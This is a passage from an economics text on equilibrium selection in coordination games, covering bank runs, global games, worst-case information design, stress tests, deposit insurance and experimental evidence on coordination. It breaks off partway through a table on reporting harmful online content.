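Potential maximisation also has an evolutionary version. Suppose people in the fixed group make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, so that the odds of joining are e^(g/T), where g is the gain from joining and T measures how erratic people are. The time the group spends with everyone in the project, divided by the time it spends with everyone safe, is then

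e^((1 − 3x)/T).

At x = 0.2 and T = 0.1, the ratio is about 55. With equal mistake rates of 1%, the same three people would spend 99 times as long playing safe. Stochastic stability and global games therefore disagree in this example because of an assumption about mistakes, which Bergin and Lipman said was the weakest part of the evolutionary models.

### When the shape of the errors matters

The equilibrium that a global game selects can depend on how the errors are distributed, as Frankel and colleagues found. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that nothing else in the surrounding model matters. In the three-person game, for example, the selection would be the same if people were unsure about the project's value instead of the safe payoff. Basteck and colleagues also combine their results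 with earlier ones to show when the number of players and actions is enough to guarantee that the selection doesn't depend on the errors.

| | Errors never matter | Errors can matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical players** | Any number of players with two actions; two players with three actions | Two players with four actions; three players with three actions |
| **Different players** | Two players, at least one with only two actions | Two players with three actions each; three players with two actions each |

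The three-person project is in the safe group as long as everyone has the same payoffs. A ring of three firms shows what can go wrong when payoffs differ. Firm A's investment pays off only if B invests, B's only if C invests, and C's only if A invests. A risks little, so it invests if it thinks B is at least 1% likely to invest. B and C each need to think the next firm is at least 85% likely to invest. All three investing and none investing are both equilibria.

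Suppose each firm sees business conditions with a small private error and invests if its estimate is above a cutoff. B needs to be fairly sure that C will invest, so B's cutoff must be some distance above C's. C's must likewise be some distance above A's. A's cutoff can be well below B's, but not so far below that B's chance of investing is less than 1%. All three can invest only if this maximum gap is at least as big as the other two gaps combined.

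With normally distributed errors, A tolerates a gap of up to 3.29 standard deviations, and the other two gaps add up to 2.93, so all three firms invest. With uniformly distributed errors, A tolerates only 2.97 and the other two gaps add up to 3.13, so nobody invests. The firms' payoffs are the same in both cases. To predict the outcome, an analyst would have to know how likely large errors are, which is hard to estimate from data.

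Different payoffs do not always cause this problem. Basteck and colleagues study a game in which output depends on the lowest contribution. With two levels of effort, the game is the same as the three-person project, except that people can have different safe payoffs. The global game selects the project when the safe payoffs add up to less than 1, whatever the shape of the errors. Safe payoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 therefore lead to the project, even though the third person has a good alternative.

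The sum of the safe payoffs matters because the three people cannot all be confident at once that the others will join. Each person's margin is how far her estimate lies on the joining side of her cutoff, and exactly one of the three has the smallest margin. The probability that a person at her cutoff gives to both others joining equals the probability that she has the smallest margin, so the three probabilities add up to 1. If the safe payoffs add up to more than 1, no set of cutoffs can make all three willing to join. Potential maximisation gives the same condition.

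Basteck and colleagues also show that an option nobody uses can change which equilibrium is selected. Three lenders each decide whether to lend 1 to a firm. Refusing pays 1. An unsecured loan pays 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if exactly one does, and 2 if both do. Under the uniform belief, an unsecured loan pays 8/9 on average, so the lenders refuse.

The firm then offers a secured loan as well. It pays 2/3 if neither of the others lends, 4/3 if the firm is partly funded, and 3/2 if the firm is fully funded, but full funding now requires at least one of the other two loans to be unsecured. We compare neighbouring options in pairs under the uniform belief. A secured loan has an expected payoff of 10/9, against 1 for refusing, and an unsecured loan has an expected payoff of 14/9, against 13/9 for a secured one. The global game therefore selects unsecured lending by all three, whatever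 the shape of the errors. Lending without security is less risky because the others might choose the secured loan instead of refusing. Payoff dominance predicts that all three lend whether or not the secured loan is offered, which implies that the collateral is unnecessary.

### Which mismatches disappear

The selection rules also lead to different conclusions about making depositors' information more alike. In the three-signal bank game, where only middle types have a real choice, suppose a middle type believes the other depositor is a low type with probability a and a high type with probability b.

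If middle types stay, one who runs instead loses x − a. If they run, one who stays instead loses 1 − x − b. Staying is risk dominant when the first loss is larger, that is, when

x > (1 + a − b)/2.

If a middle type is less likely to meet a low type, a falls, which increases the loss from leaving the calm equilibrium. If she is less likely to meet a high type, b falls, which increases the loss from leaving the run. These effects cancel if both probabilities fall by the same amount, which is why moving from independent signals (G) to a 0.4 chance of seeing the same post (F) leaves the cutoff at 1/2.

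In the table's last two rows, only mismatches between a middle type and one of her neighbours become rarer. Their probability falls from 0.333 to 0.133, and the difference goes to exact matches. Both changes make information more similar in the CAD order.

| Structure | a | b | Chance that signals differ | Staying risk dominant for x above | Both equilibria exist for x from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
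| G | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Fewer low–middle mismatches | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.4 | 0.133 to 0.667 |
| Fewer middle–high mismatches | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.6 | 0.333 to 0.867 |

F removes twice as much disagreement as either of the last two structures but doesn't affect the risk-dominance cutoff, so under this rule the kind of disagreement removed matters more than the amount. Removing low–middle mismatches halves the expected number of runners at a bank with x = 0.45, from 4/3 to 2/3, while removing middle–high mismatches doubles the expected number at a bank with x = 0.55.

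The one-sided changes also end the conflict between regulators who expect the best equilibrium and those who expect the worst. Removing low–middle mismatches widens the range of banks where the smaller run is possible without changing the range for the larger run. A regulator who counts runners therefore has no reason to oppose it, whether she expects the largest run, the smallest run or the risk-dominant outcome. Payoff dominance selects the smaller run whenever it is an equilibrium, because middle types are better off in it. Removing middle–high mismatches can only increase the number of runners under any of these rules. Basak and colleagues compare whole sets of equilibria across many games, so their theorem must cover both kinds of change. A regulator concerned with one type of bank can check which posts people have stopped disagreeing about.

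The conclusion still depends on her measure of harm. If a strong bank fails only when both depositors run, and only low types run, removing low–middle mismatches raises the probability of failure from 0.111 to 0.178 because low types meet each other more often.

With three people and a sharp threshold, even balanced homogenisation can move the cutoff. In the project that needs all three, low types never join, high types always do, and middle types choose between joining and a safe payoff of x. If everyone reads separate posts, potential maximisation selects the equilibrium where middle types join when x is below 0.259. If all three see the same post with probability 0.4, the cutoff rises to 0.289, because people with the same news are more likely to join together. If middle types instead hold independent fifty-fifty beliefs about whether other middle types will join, the cutoff is 0.25 in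 both cases. When the project needs only two people, sharing posts lowers the potential-maximising cutoff from 0.741 to 0.711.

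## Designing policy against the worst equilibrium

A regulator who cannot predict which equilibrium people will play can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Under adversarial selection, she assumes people will play the equilibrium that is worst for her. The pessimist in Basak and colleagues' argument makes this assumption by expecting the largest run.

Most work on information design, the study of what an authority should tell people to influence their choices, assumes that people will play the equilibrium the authority wants. The authority recommends an action to each person and checks that each would follow the recommendation if everyone else did. This condition, called obedience, makes following the recommendations an equilibrium, but there may be others. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*,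 ask what the authority can achieve if people instead play the equilibrium in which the fewest do what it wants.

One reason to expect the worst equilibrium is that people keep doing what they did before until switching is the only sensible choice, an argument Morris and colleagues take from a 1994 work by Cooper. It predicts that existing depositors will leave their money in, so it is more worrying for a bank that has to attract new money. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) give the more practical reason that policymakers worried about runs typically don't trust the market to behave as they would like.

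### The price of ruling out a run

Suppose θ = 0.3 in the two-depositor game and a regulator can pay depositors to stay. If she is an optimist, she pays nothing, because it is already an equilibrium for both to stay.

If she expects risk-dominant play, she has to offer each depositor a subsidy of just over 0.2, so that θ plus the subsidy exceeds the cutoff of 1/2. Both depositors running is still an equilibrium, because a depositor who stays while the other runs gets about 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5.

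To remove the run equilibrium, the regulator must pay at least one depositor enough to stay even if the other runs, which takes just over 0.7. The other depositor then knows that the first will stay, so she stays without being paid and gets a payoff of 0.3. If the regulator has to make both depositors the same offer, it must pay each of them just over 0.7, since with any lower offer each would still run if she expected the other to. The table shows the total cost, ignoring the tiny extra amount needed to break ties.

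| What the regulator wants | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying is an equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Staying is risk dominant | 0.4 | 0 |
| Staying is the only equilibrium, with different offers | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Staying is the only equilibrium, with the same offer to both | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Economists call the third approach divide and conquer. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studies someone who contracts with many people whose decisions affect one another, and asks what happens if she cannot choose the equilibrium or cannot offer people different contracts. In the bank example, having to treat depositors alike doubles the regulator's cost if she cannot choose the equilibrium. If she can choose it, she pays nothing, even if she has to treat them alike.

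The regulator ranks ten depositors and pays each just enough to stay if only those ranked higher stay. When staying pays θ − 1 plus the share of the other nine who stay, the payments at θ = 0.3 are 0.7, 0.59, 0.48, 0.37, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.03, and the last three depositors get nothing. The total is about 2.57, compared with 7 if everyone gets the same offer. Identical depositors therefore receive very different amounts for doing the same thing. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, found the same pattern in a model of workers whose effort makes a joint project more likely to succeed. In that model, the best scheme gives every worker a different reward exactly when the project has increasing returns to effort.

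Divide and conquer depends on people knowing one another's contracts. The unpaid depositor stays because she knows what the regulator has offered the other depositor. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when offers are public, but not when they are private and people hold passive beliefs. A person with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change her view of what the others were offered.

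The regulator can pay less if depositors see θ with small private errors, because the global game then has only one equilibrium. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* derives the subsidies that make everyone act when the state is above a chosen level and not below it. Each person's subsidy equals the payoff from not acting, minus the chosen state, minus the average effect of the others' actions under the uniform belief. In the bank game, running pays 0, and the other depositor's choice changes the payoff from staying by −1 or 0. For a target of 0.3, the subsidy is therefore

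0 − 0.3 − (−1 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

This is the risk-dominance price again, but now it makes the equilibrium unique. At θ = 0.3, each depositor would run if she were sure the other would, but neither has reason to be sure of that.

In this model, the planner sets the subsidies before she knows θ, so paying too much can also do harm. If she paid one depositor 0.7, both would stay at any θ above about 0.15, including at banks she did not want to support. The lower price depends on depositors having mostly private information. If they all watched the same precise public forecast, the run equilibrium could return.

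### Invitations in a hidden order

Divide and conquer uses an order that everyone knows. Morris and colleagues show that a designer can often do better by leaving people unsure of their place in the order. Suppose a depositor at θ = 0.3 thinks she is equally likely to be first or second in line, and expects the other depositor to stay only if the other is ahead of her. Staying then pays her an average of (−0.7 + 0.3)/2 = −0.2 before any subsidy, so a subsidy of just over 0.2 is enough to make her stay.

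This is an example of sequential obedience, which requires that each person would follow a recommendation to act even if she expected only the people ahead of her in a random, hidden order to act.

An example from Morris and colleagues shows how this works when the designer can offer information but no money. Two firms decide whether to invest, which costs one firm 7 and the other 8. Each gains 3 from investing if the other also invests, and 9 if conditions are good, which happens half the time. The designer knows the conditions and wants as much investment as possible.

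If she could choose the equilibrium, she would always tell the low-cost firm to invest. She would tell the high-cost firm to invest whenever conditions are good and 80% of the time when they are bad. When told to invest, the high-cost firm believes conditions are good with probability 5/9, so its expected gain from investing is 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 and it is just willing to comply. On average, 1.9 firms invest. But if each firm expects the other not to invest, the low-cost firm expects to lose 2.5 by investing and the high-cost firm 3, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither invests.

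The designer does best against the worst equilibrium by encouraging either both firms or neither. It encourages them whenever conditions are good and just under half the time when conditions are bad, so a firm that receives encouragement thinks there is about a 2/3 chance that conditions are good. The low-cost firm then expects −1 from investing alone and 2 from investing with the other firm, while the high-cost firm expects −2 and 1. Both expect to lose by investing alone, so if the encouragement were public, neither firm investing would still be an equilibrium.

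Suppose instead that the low-cost firm comes first in the hidden order two thirds of the time. If each firm counts only on a firm ahead of it, their expected gains are

low-cost firm: (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0

high-cost firm: (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0.

When conditions are bad, the designer encourages investment slightly less than half the time, so both gains are just above zero. She can therefore get almost 1.5 firms to invest on average, even in the worst equilibrium.

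The firms still decide at the same time, and the order exists only in the signals. The designer draws a whole number at random from a very wide range, then sends that number plus 1 to the first firm in the order and that number plus 2 to the second. Occasionally, when conditions are good, she sends both firms the number 1. A firm that sees 1 is almost sure that conditions are good and both firms saw 1, so it invests whatever the other does. A firm that sees 2 knows that the other saw either 1 or 3. If the other saw 1, it will invest, and that possibility is enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning then extends to firms that see 3, 4 and so on, much as it extends from one signal to the next in a global game.

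Morris and colleagues prove that every outcome a designer can achieve in the worst equilibrium satisfies sequential obedience. The converse is nearly true if acting is dominant in at least one state. They also find that the designer usually wants everyone to act or nobody to, if the game has a potential function and the players' payoffs are not too different. In the example, the potential when both firms invest is 6 in good conditions and −12 in bad ones. The designer can have both firms invest in some bad cases as well as the good ones, until the average potential reaches zero. This happens when the added bad cases make up a quarter of all cases, since 0.5 × 6 = 0.25 × 12.

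Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, turn this result into a simple procedure that gives each state a score, sorts the states, and encourages action in those above a threshold. In their numerical tests on vaccination and technology adoption, assuming the best equilibrium consistently overstated the welfare a designer could count on.

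### What a stress test should reveal

Bank supervisors usually publish one result for everyone, so they can't use hidden orders. Inostroza and Pavan show that public announcements can still work if investors already have private information. In their model, many investors decide whether to lend to a bank, which survives if the share who lend is above 1 − θ. The supervisor commits to a disclosure rule before learning θ, and investors then play the equilibrium that is worst for her.

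Inostroza and Pavan first show that an optimal test can always lead everyone to take the same action. Suppose some disclosure would leave investors divided. The supervisor can work out whether the bank would survive even then, and announce that as well. A pass rules out the conditions in which the bank would have failed, which are the ones in which investing loses money. Those who were going to invest still want to, and the others now learn that the bank will survive, so they invest too. After a fail, nobody invests. The same banks survive as would have without the added announcement.

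This does not mean that the supervisor should publish everything she knows. Suppose an investor gains 0.4 if the bank survives and loses 0.6 if it fails. Before investors receive any information, all values of θ in a wide range are equally likely. Each investor then sees θ with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The next table, calculated from Inostroza and Pavan's model, shows which banks fail in the worst equilibrium.

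| What the supervisor announces | Banks that fail |
|---|---|
| The exact value of θ | θ up to 1 |
| Nothing | θ up to 0.6 |
| Pass if θ is above 0.521 | θ up to 0.521 |
| Pass if θ is between 0.45 and 0.50, or above 0.521 | θ up to 0.45, and between 0.50 and 0.521 |

If investors played the best equilibrium, the supervisor could pass every bank with θ above 0. If they play the worst one, publishing θ is more harmful than silence, because it again becomes an equilibrium for nobody to invest, even in a bank with θ of 0.8. A pass works because it leaves investors unsure why the others are investing. Some may have signals so good that they would invest whatever the others did, while others invest because they expect those investors to.

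The pass mark can't be much lower than 0.521. Without a test, the undecided investor has a signal of 0.62, so she already knows that θ is at least 0.52. She learns nothing from a pass if the mark is below 0.52, but if the mark is slightly higher, a pass rules out some of the cases in which she would lose money, so she invests.

The test in the last row of the table passes a bank at 0.47 but fails a stronger one at 0.51, which a supervisor might find hard to defend in public. Passing the weaker group doesn't worry the investor with a signal of 0.62, who knows that the bank is not in that group. Investors with somewhat lower signals are less sure, but failing the banks between 0.50 and 0.521 rules out enough bad cases to keep them confident. Inostroza and Pavan prove that a single pass mark is best if the value of saving a bank rises fast enough with its strength, and if private signals are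 too imprecise for the critical investor to rule out hopeless banks.

Pass or fail grades, with or without a single pass mark, are enough if a higher private signal is always better news, meaning that no public announcement can change which of two investors is more optimistic. In that case, if every detailed version of a pass persuades investors, a simple pass that combines them will too.

More detail can help when this condition fails. In an example from Inostroza and Pavan, θ is between −1 and 2, and investors need a survival probability slightly above one half to invest. If the supervisor passes every bank with θ above 0, investors give a passing bank only a one-half chance of surviving without them, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody invests. She can save all these banks by also announcing whether θ is close to 1. One of the two private signals is good news when θ is close to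 1, and the other is good news when it isn't. Either announcement therefore gives one group enough confidence to invest whatever the others do, which leads everyone else to invest too.

### Silence backed by a promise

A designer who can respond as events unfold may be able to achieve the best equilibrium. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) studies people who can change their action only at random moments and who see what share of the population is taking each action. The designer says nothing while people do what she wants. If too many stop, she releases public news that will probably make people slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic.

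Suppose depositors think their bank is sound with probability 0.60. News could raise this to 0.62 with probability 0.9 or lower it to 0.42 with probability 0.1. The average must be 0.60, because people can't expect news to change their minds in a particular direction. If staying is dominant at 0.62, a depositor at 0.60 knows that a run would probably set off news that ends it, so she has little reason to join. Depositors at 0.58 can then expect news that would probably move them to 0.60, so the same reasoning applies to them, and then to depositors at lower probabilities.

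Koh and colleagues prove that these promises can remove every equilibrium except the best one, as long as staying is worthwhile when everyone else stays. If beliefs are so pessimistic that staying isn't worthwhile even then, the designer has to release some news immediately. Because the bad news they choose never makes staying hopeless, the designer is willing to keep her promise if a run begins.

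The result is impressive, but it requires a bank supervisor to know more than depositors do, control the news they receive, and respond faster than they can withdraw. The model also assumes that everyone has the same payoffs.

### Deposit insurance

Subsidies for staying cost money whenever they work, whereas the promise described earlier, to compensate a depositor who stays alone, removes the run equilibrium at no cost. Chan (2025) notes in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that contracts that depend on other people's actions usually make it easy to secure a single equilibrium but are often impractical. Deposit insurance is an important case where governments do offer something similar.

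The promise of compensation works only if depositors believe it. At θ = 0.3, a depositor who expects the other depositor to run will stay only if she thinks the chance of being compensated is above 0.7. Koh and colleagues, citing a 2023 work by Dybvig, note that deposit insurance might not always be credible.

The other problem is moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. Real deposit insurance covers losses from bad investments as well as from other people's withdrawals. Suppose a bank can make a safe investment that gives θ = 0.6, or a gamble that gives 1.4 or −0.6 with equal probability. The gamble is worse on average, at 0.4. Depositors see the bank's choice but must decide whether to stay before they know the gamble's outcome. If both stay, the bank's owners get θ when it is positive and nothing otherwise. If both run, the owners get nothing.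 The owners therefore prefer the gamble, which gives them 0.7 on average, as long as depositors stay.

If uninsured depositors follow risk dominance, they stay when the bank is safe and run when it gambles, so the owners choose safety. If insurance covers all losses, depositors stay either way and the owners gamble. The insurer then pays out 0.6 on average, because half the time each of the two depositors loses 0.6.

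Insurance does not always weaken discipline in this way. Even without insurance, owners gamble if depositors always play the best equilibrium and stay at both safe and risky banks. Owners also have no reason to be careful if depositors always play the worst equilibrium, because depositors then run on both. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium would therefore accept the gambling, since a bank that pays 0.4 on average is better than one that always suffers a run. The moral-hazard objection is strongest if depositors can tell risky banks from safe ones and would run only on the risky ones.

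### When caution is worth its price

If a policy leaves only one equilibrium, a regulator no longer needs a theory of selection. This is the best argument for designing against the worst case, since there is little evidence about how likely each equilibrium is, and the policy itself may change those odds. The argument is weaker when the policy improves the worst equilibrium but leaves others in place. Assuming adversarial selection then means ignoring the policy's effects on the other equilibria, some of which may be much more likely.

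Chan points out that contracts designed for the worst case may give up large profits if people would have coordinated anyway. In the two-depositor game at θ = 0.3, a run costs the depositors a total of 0.6. A subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to depositors, but suppose that raising it through taxes wastes an extra 20%. The divide-and-conquer subsidy of 0.7 then wastes 0.14, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a run without it is above 23%. If both depositors must get the same offer, that chance has to be above 47%. Adversarial selection sets this chance to 100%, which would justify either subsidy even at a bank where a run was very unlikely.

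If a run also costs the rest of the economy 5, divide and conquer is worthwhile whenever the chance of a run is above 2.5%. A regulator who can't estimate that chance precisely may still be confident that it is higher than that.

She can also choose a policy between the two extremes, such as paying each depositor 0.2. This protects against a run if the depositors follow risk dominance, but not if each is certain that the other will run. If she is willing to assign probabilities to the equilibria, she can compare policies by their expected results, as Ennis and Keister do.

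Chan finds that protection against the worst equilibrium sometimes costs nothing extra. If a game has a weighted potential function, which allows players to count for different amounts, one divide-and-conquer scheme is optimal for every selection rule at least as pessimistic as potential maximisation. The result requires some conditions on how players' actions interact, and the designer must be able to charge people as well as pay them. At θ = 0.3, a regulator could pay one depositor 0.7 to stay and charge the second just under 0.3, which is less than the second depositor gains from staying. The net cost is 0.4, the same as making staying risk dominant, but this scheme also eliminates the run equilibrium. A government might struggle to explain why it was charging one depositor and paying another, but a company can more easily vary its prices to get people to join its platform or investors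 to back a project.

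## Evidence on which equilibrium people play

How much a regulator should pay to rule out a run depends on how often people would run without the payment. Economists have studied this in laboratories, where they set the payoffs and know every equilibrium, and in records of real bank runs, where they do neither. The laboratory results don't favour a single selection rule. Pairs of players often do better than risk dominance predicts, while large groups can do much worse than payoff dominance predicts.

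### When everyone is needed

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked people to choose repeatedly among seven levels of effort. A person's payoff rose with the lowest effort in her group and fell with her own. For illustration, suppose each person earns twice the group's lowest effort minus her own. Each then earns 7 if everyone chooses 7, but only 1 if everyone chooses 1. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same level is an equilibrium.

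Payoff dominance selects an effort of 7 whatever the size of the group, but large groups did not settle on 7. In experiments with this game, behaviour tends to settle quickly on the lowest effort, according to Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, report that pairs reach the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reach it only after they have coordinated well in another version of the game.

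The rules that allow for doubt about other people correctly predict what large groups do. In the illustration, raising everyone's effort by one level is a joint project in which each person gives up 1 and receives 2 if everyone takes part. A person who stays out keeps the 1, so the safe payoff is half the project's payoff. For 15 people, a global game selects the project only if the safe payoff is below 1/15 of the project's, so it predicts that effort falls to the lowest level. Risk dominance makes the same prediction. For two people, the cutoff under both rules is exactly one half, so neither predicts what a pair will do.

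Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, found that the results closely match the evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept from biology for behavior that a few people doing something else cannot displace. Suppose everyone in the illustration chooses 7 and one person drops to 6. Her earnings fall from 7 to 6, but everyone else's fall to 5. If people copy whoever is doing relatively well, her choice spreads. A group already at 1 is stable because nobody can choose a lower number, and a person who tries 2 earns less than everyone else.

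### How much doubt the better outcome can survive

Stag hunts are simpler, because each player relies on only one other person. In the first experiment on them, published in 1992, Cooper and colleagues used payoffs that made the safe option, hare, risk dominant. Most people chose hare, and risk dominance came to be seen as the rule that predicts behaviour.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested that reputation by pooling data on 970 people from eight experiments. Participants could not talk beforehand, and their partners changed between rounds. Hare was risk dominant in 14 of the 18 sets of payoffs, and stag in two. Most people hunted stag by the eighth round in both sets where stag was risk dominant. But where hare was risk dominant, the share hunting stag ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

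A graded measure, the basin of attraction, did better. For stag, it is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. In the two-depositor game, the basin of staying is θ, the bank's strength, while risk dominance depends only on whether θ is above one half.

In the first round of the pooled experiments, people were about 19 percentage points more likely to hunt stag when it was risk dominant, controlling for the size of stag's basin of attraction, and basin size itself had no clear effect. By the eighth round, a 0.1 increase in basin size was associated with a rise of roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of hunting stag, and risk dominance had no additional effect. With experience, people seem to learn how unsure they can be of their partner and still do better by hunting stag.

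Most of the pooled experiments had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the range. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts, each with different payoffs, in every round. People again chose stag more often when basins were larger, but at mid-sized basins they chose it less often than people in the earlier experiments, who had played one game at a time. Across both sets of data, risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag.

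Some of the experiments paid people in chances of winning a prize, which should make even a cautious person maximise her average payoff. This way of paying made no consistent difference to the results, which counts against explaining them by attitudes to risk, as the model of Mohammadi and colleagues would.

The difference between a cutoff and a gradual effect matters to a regulator. The stag hunt experiments suggest that raising a bank's strength from 0.6 to 0.8 would make staying more common, whereas risk dominance predicts no change. The size of the increase would depend on the setting. Even with the same basin of 0.2, results varied widely between experiments, and people hunted stag more in those where the same two players could expect to meet more often.

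### Cutoffs in a laboratory currency attack

Heinemann and colleagues tested global games with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. Each person chose between a safe payoff and a risky action that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky action stood for attacking a currency, though the instructions never mentioned one. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and an attack needed fewer people when Y was higher. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw a private signal within 10 of it.

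Each person made 160 decisions, and nearly everyone came to use a cutoff, attacking above some value and playing safe below it. The next table compares the average cutoffs of inexperienced groups with two predictions. The second column, calculated from the rules of the experiment, gives the number of attackers needed at the payoff-dominant cutoff.

| Safe payoff | Attackers needed | Payoff dominance | Global game | Observed, public Y | Observed, private signals |
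|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 50 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 50 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 9 of 15 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 15 of 15 | 20 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 44.2 |

The global-game column gives the limit for very small errors. Allowing for the actual size of the errors changes it by one or two points.

With public information, the observed cutoffs in the table's four rows, from top to bottom, lie 16%, 20%, 49% and 85% of the way from the payoff-dominant prediction to the global-game prediction. Groups came close to their best outcome when five attackers were enough, and stayed near the global-game prediction when the best outcome required all 15. This fits the fall to the lowest effort in van Huyck and colleagues' groups, where one person could hold everyone back. But the safe payoff also differs between rows, and the first and third rows rest on only two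 sessions for each kind of information, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Payoff dominance also wrongly implies that the number of attackers needed doesn't affect the cutoff. With a safe payoff of 20, requiring more attackers raised the cutoff by about 14. The global game predicts the direction of such changes well but is poor at predicting their size.

Past play also affected cutoffs. At a safe payoff of 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people who had seen their group coordinate well came to trust it more. A selection rule based only on payoffs can't account for this effect.

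### Does public information make behaviour erratic?

Groups who all saw Y were no harder to predict than groups with private signals, though they should have been if public information brings back several equilibria. With public information, a single value of Y cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of 26 cases. With private signals this happened in only 9 of 24 cases, partly because the signals were noisy. Cutoffs also varied about as much from group to group under both kinds of information.

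Public information lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points on average, so attacks succeeded slightly more often. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), the published version of the study, also reports only small differences, with cutoffs closer to payoff dominance under public information.

These results should ease the worry that transparency by itself makes crises arbitrary. But participants saw only a number. They had no alarming headline or falling share price to react to together, which are the usual triggers in theories of self-fulfilling panics.

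Results from other experiments differ on which equilibrium people reach. Heinemann and colleagues describe a study by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which people converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium whether information was public or private. That equilibrium also had the best worst-case payoff, so either criterion could explain the result. When all players are alike, the equilibrium that a global game selects coincides with the best reply to the uniform belief. The two can differ when players are unequal, and in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024), the best reply predicted individual choices better. People may be using something like the uniform belief as a rule of thumb.

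### More precise signals

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the precision of private signals about θ, the return on a project. Pairs of students at New York University played 50 rounds together. Joining the project cost 18 and paid θ if both students joined and θ was above 0. If θ was at least 100, joining paid θ even if the other student stayed out. Staying out paid 0. θ had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

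Theory predicts a low cutoff when signals are poor, because a player then relies mostly on the average of 50, which makes joining look attractive. As the errors in the signals shrink, the predicted cutoff rises towards 36, the risk-dominant value, because a half chance of receiving 36 just covers the cost of 18. The efficient cutoff, at which both players do best, is 18.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
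|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 |

Cutoffs were clearly lower when signals were precise, the opposite of what was predicted, although the difference between the two noisiest conditions could be due to chance. When signals had no errors, more than 77% of people set their cutoff at exactly 18.

In further sessions, Szkup and Trevino asked people what they believed. On average people judged θ well, especially when signals were reasonably precise. But they were too optimistic about their partner joining when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. The bias needn't be large. A player with a very precise signal of 27.6 is right to join if she thinks her partner will join with a probability of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 in the theory of global games.

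When signals were precise, this optimism raised people's average earnings to 34.5, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned from equilibrium play. With the noisiest signals, they earned 29.7 on average, slightly less than the 31.4 from equilibrium play.

With precise signals, Szkup and Trevino found similar cutoffs whether people kept one partner for 50 rounds or were rematched every round, so trust between partners probably doesn't explain the cutoffs. They suggest that transparency could therefore make lenders less likely to withdraw, but they caution that a two-person experiment can support only the direction of the effect.

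Heinemann and colleagues concluded, less encouragingly, that transparency may make attacks on a currency more likely. This is compatible with the finding about depositors, because in both experiments better information moved people towards the equilibrium that was best for the players themselves. Depositors do best by all leaving their money in the bank, and speculators by attacking together.

### Similar information and free-riding

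More precise signals are also more similar to each other, so Szkup and Trevino's results can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of precision. An experiment on reporting harmful online content does isolate the effect of similarity, but people in that game may prefer to leave the reporting to others.

The theory behind that experiment is Basak and colleagues' account of collective action, which the *American Economic Review* published in April 2026. It predicts, as in their two-person project, that greater similarity helps people achieve hard goals and can hinder easy ones. In the version about protests, two groups decide whether to turn out against a regime, and members of a group see the same signal about whether a change of regime is worthwhile. Basak and colleagues show that a person joins if

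(chance that change is worthwhile) × (chance that her joining decides the outcome)

is at least her cost of joining.

When information is more similar, in the sense of the CAD order, a potential participant thinks the other group is more likely to turn out if her own does. Her joining is then more likely to decide the outcome when the regime can withstand a single group, and less likely to when one group is usually enough.

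Basak and colleagues conclude that a weak authoritarian government may face larger protests if it restricts the press, because people who no longer share a source of news have less reason to leave the protesting to others. Field evidence is mixed, as the theory allows. They cite a study of Russian cities by Enikolopov and co-authors, in which people protested more where they used the same social network. They also cite an experiment in Hong Kong by Cantoni and co-authors, in which people who learned that others would protest were more tempted to stay at home.

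An example with five people shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose a post is harmful and each person's signal flags it with probability 0.6. If the signals are independent and everyone whose signal flags the post reports it, a person with a flag can calculate the probability that her report will be decisive. She can do the same calculation if, with probability one half, all five see a single shared signal.

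| Reports needed | Report decisive, independent signals | Report decisive, often shared signals |
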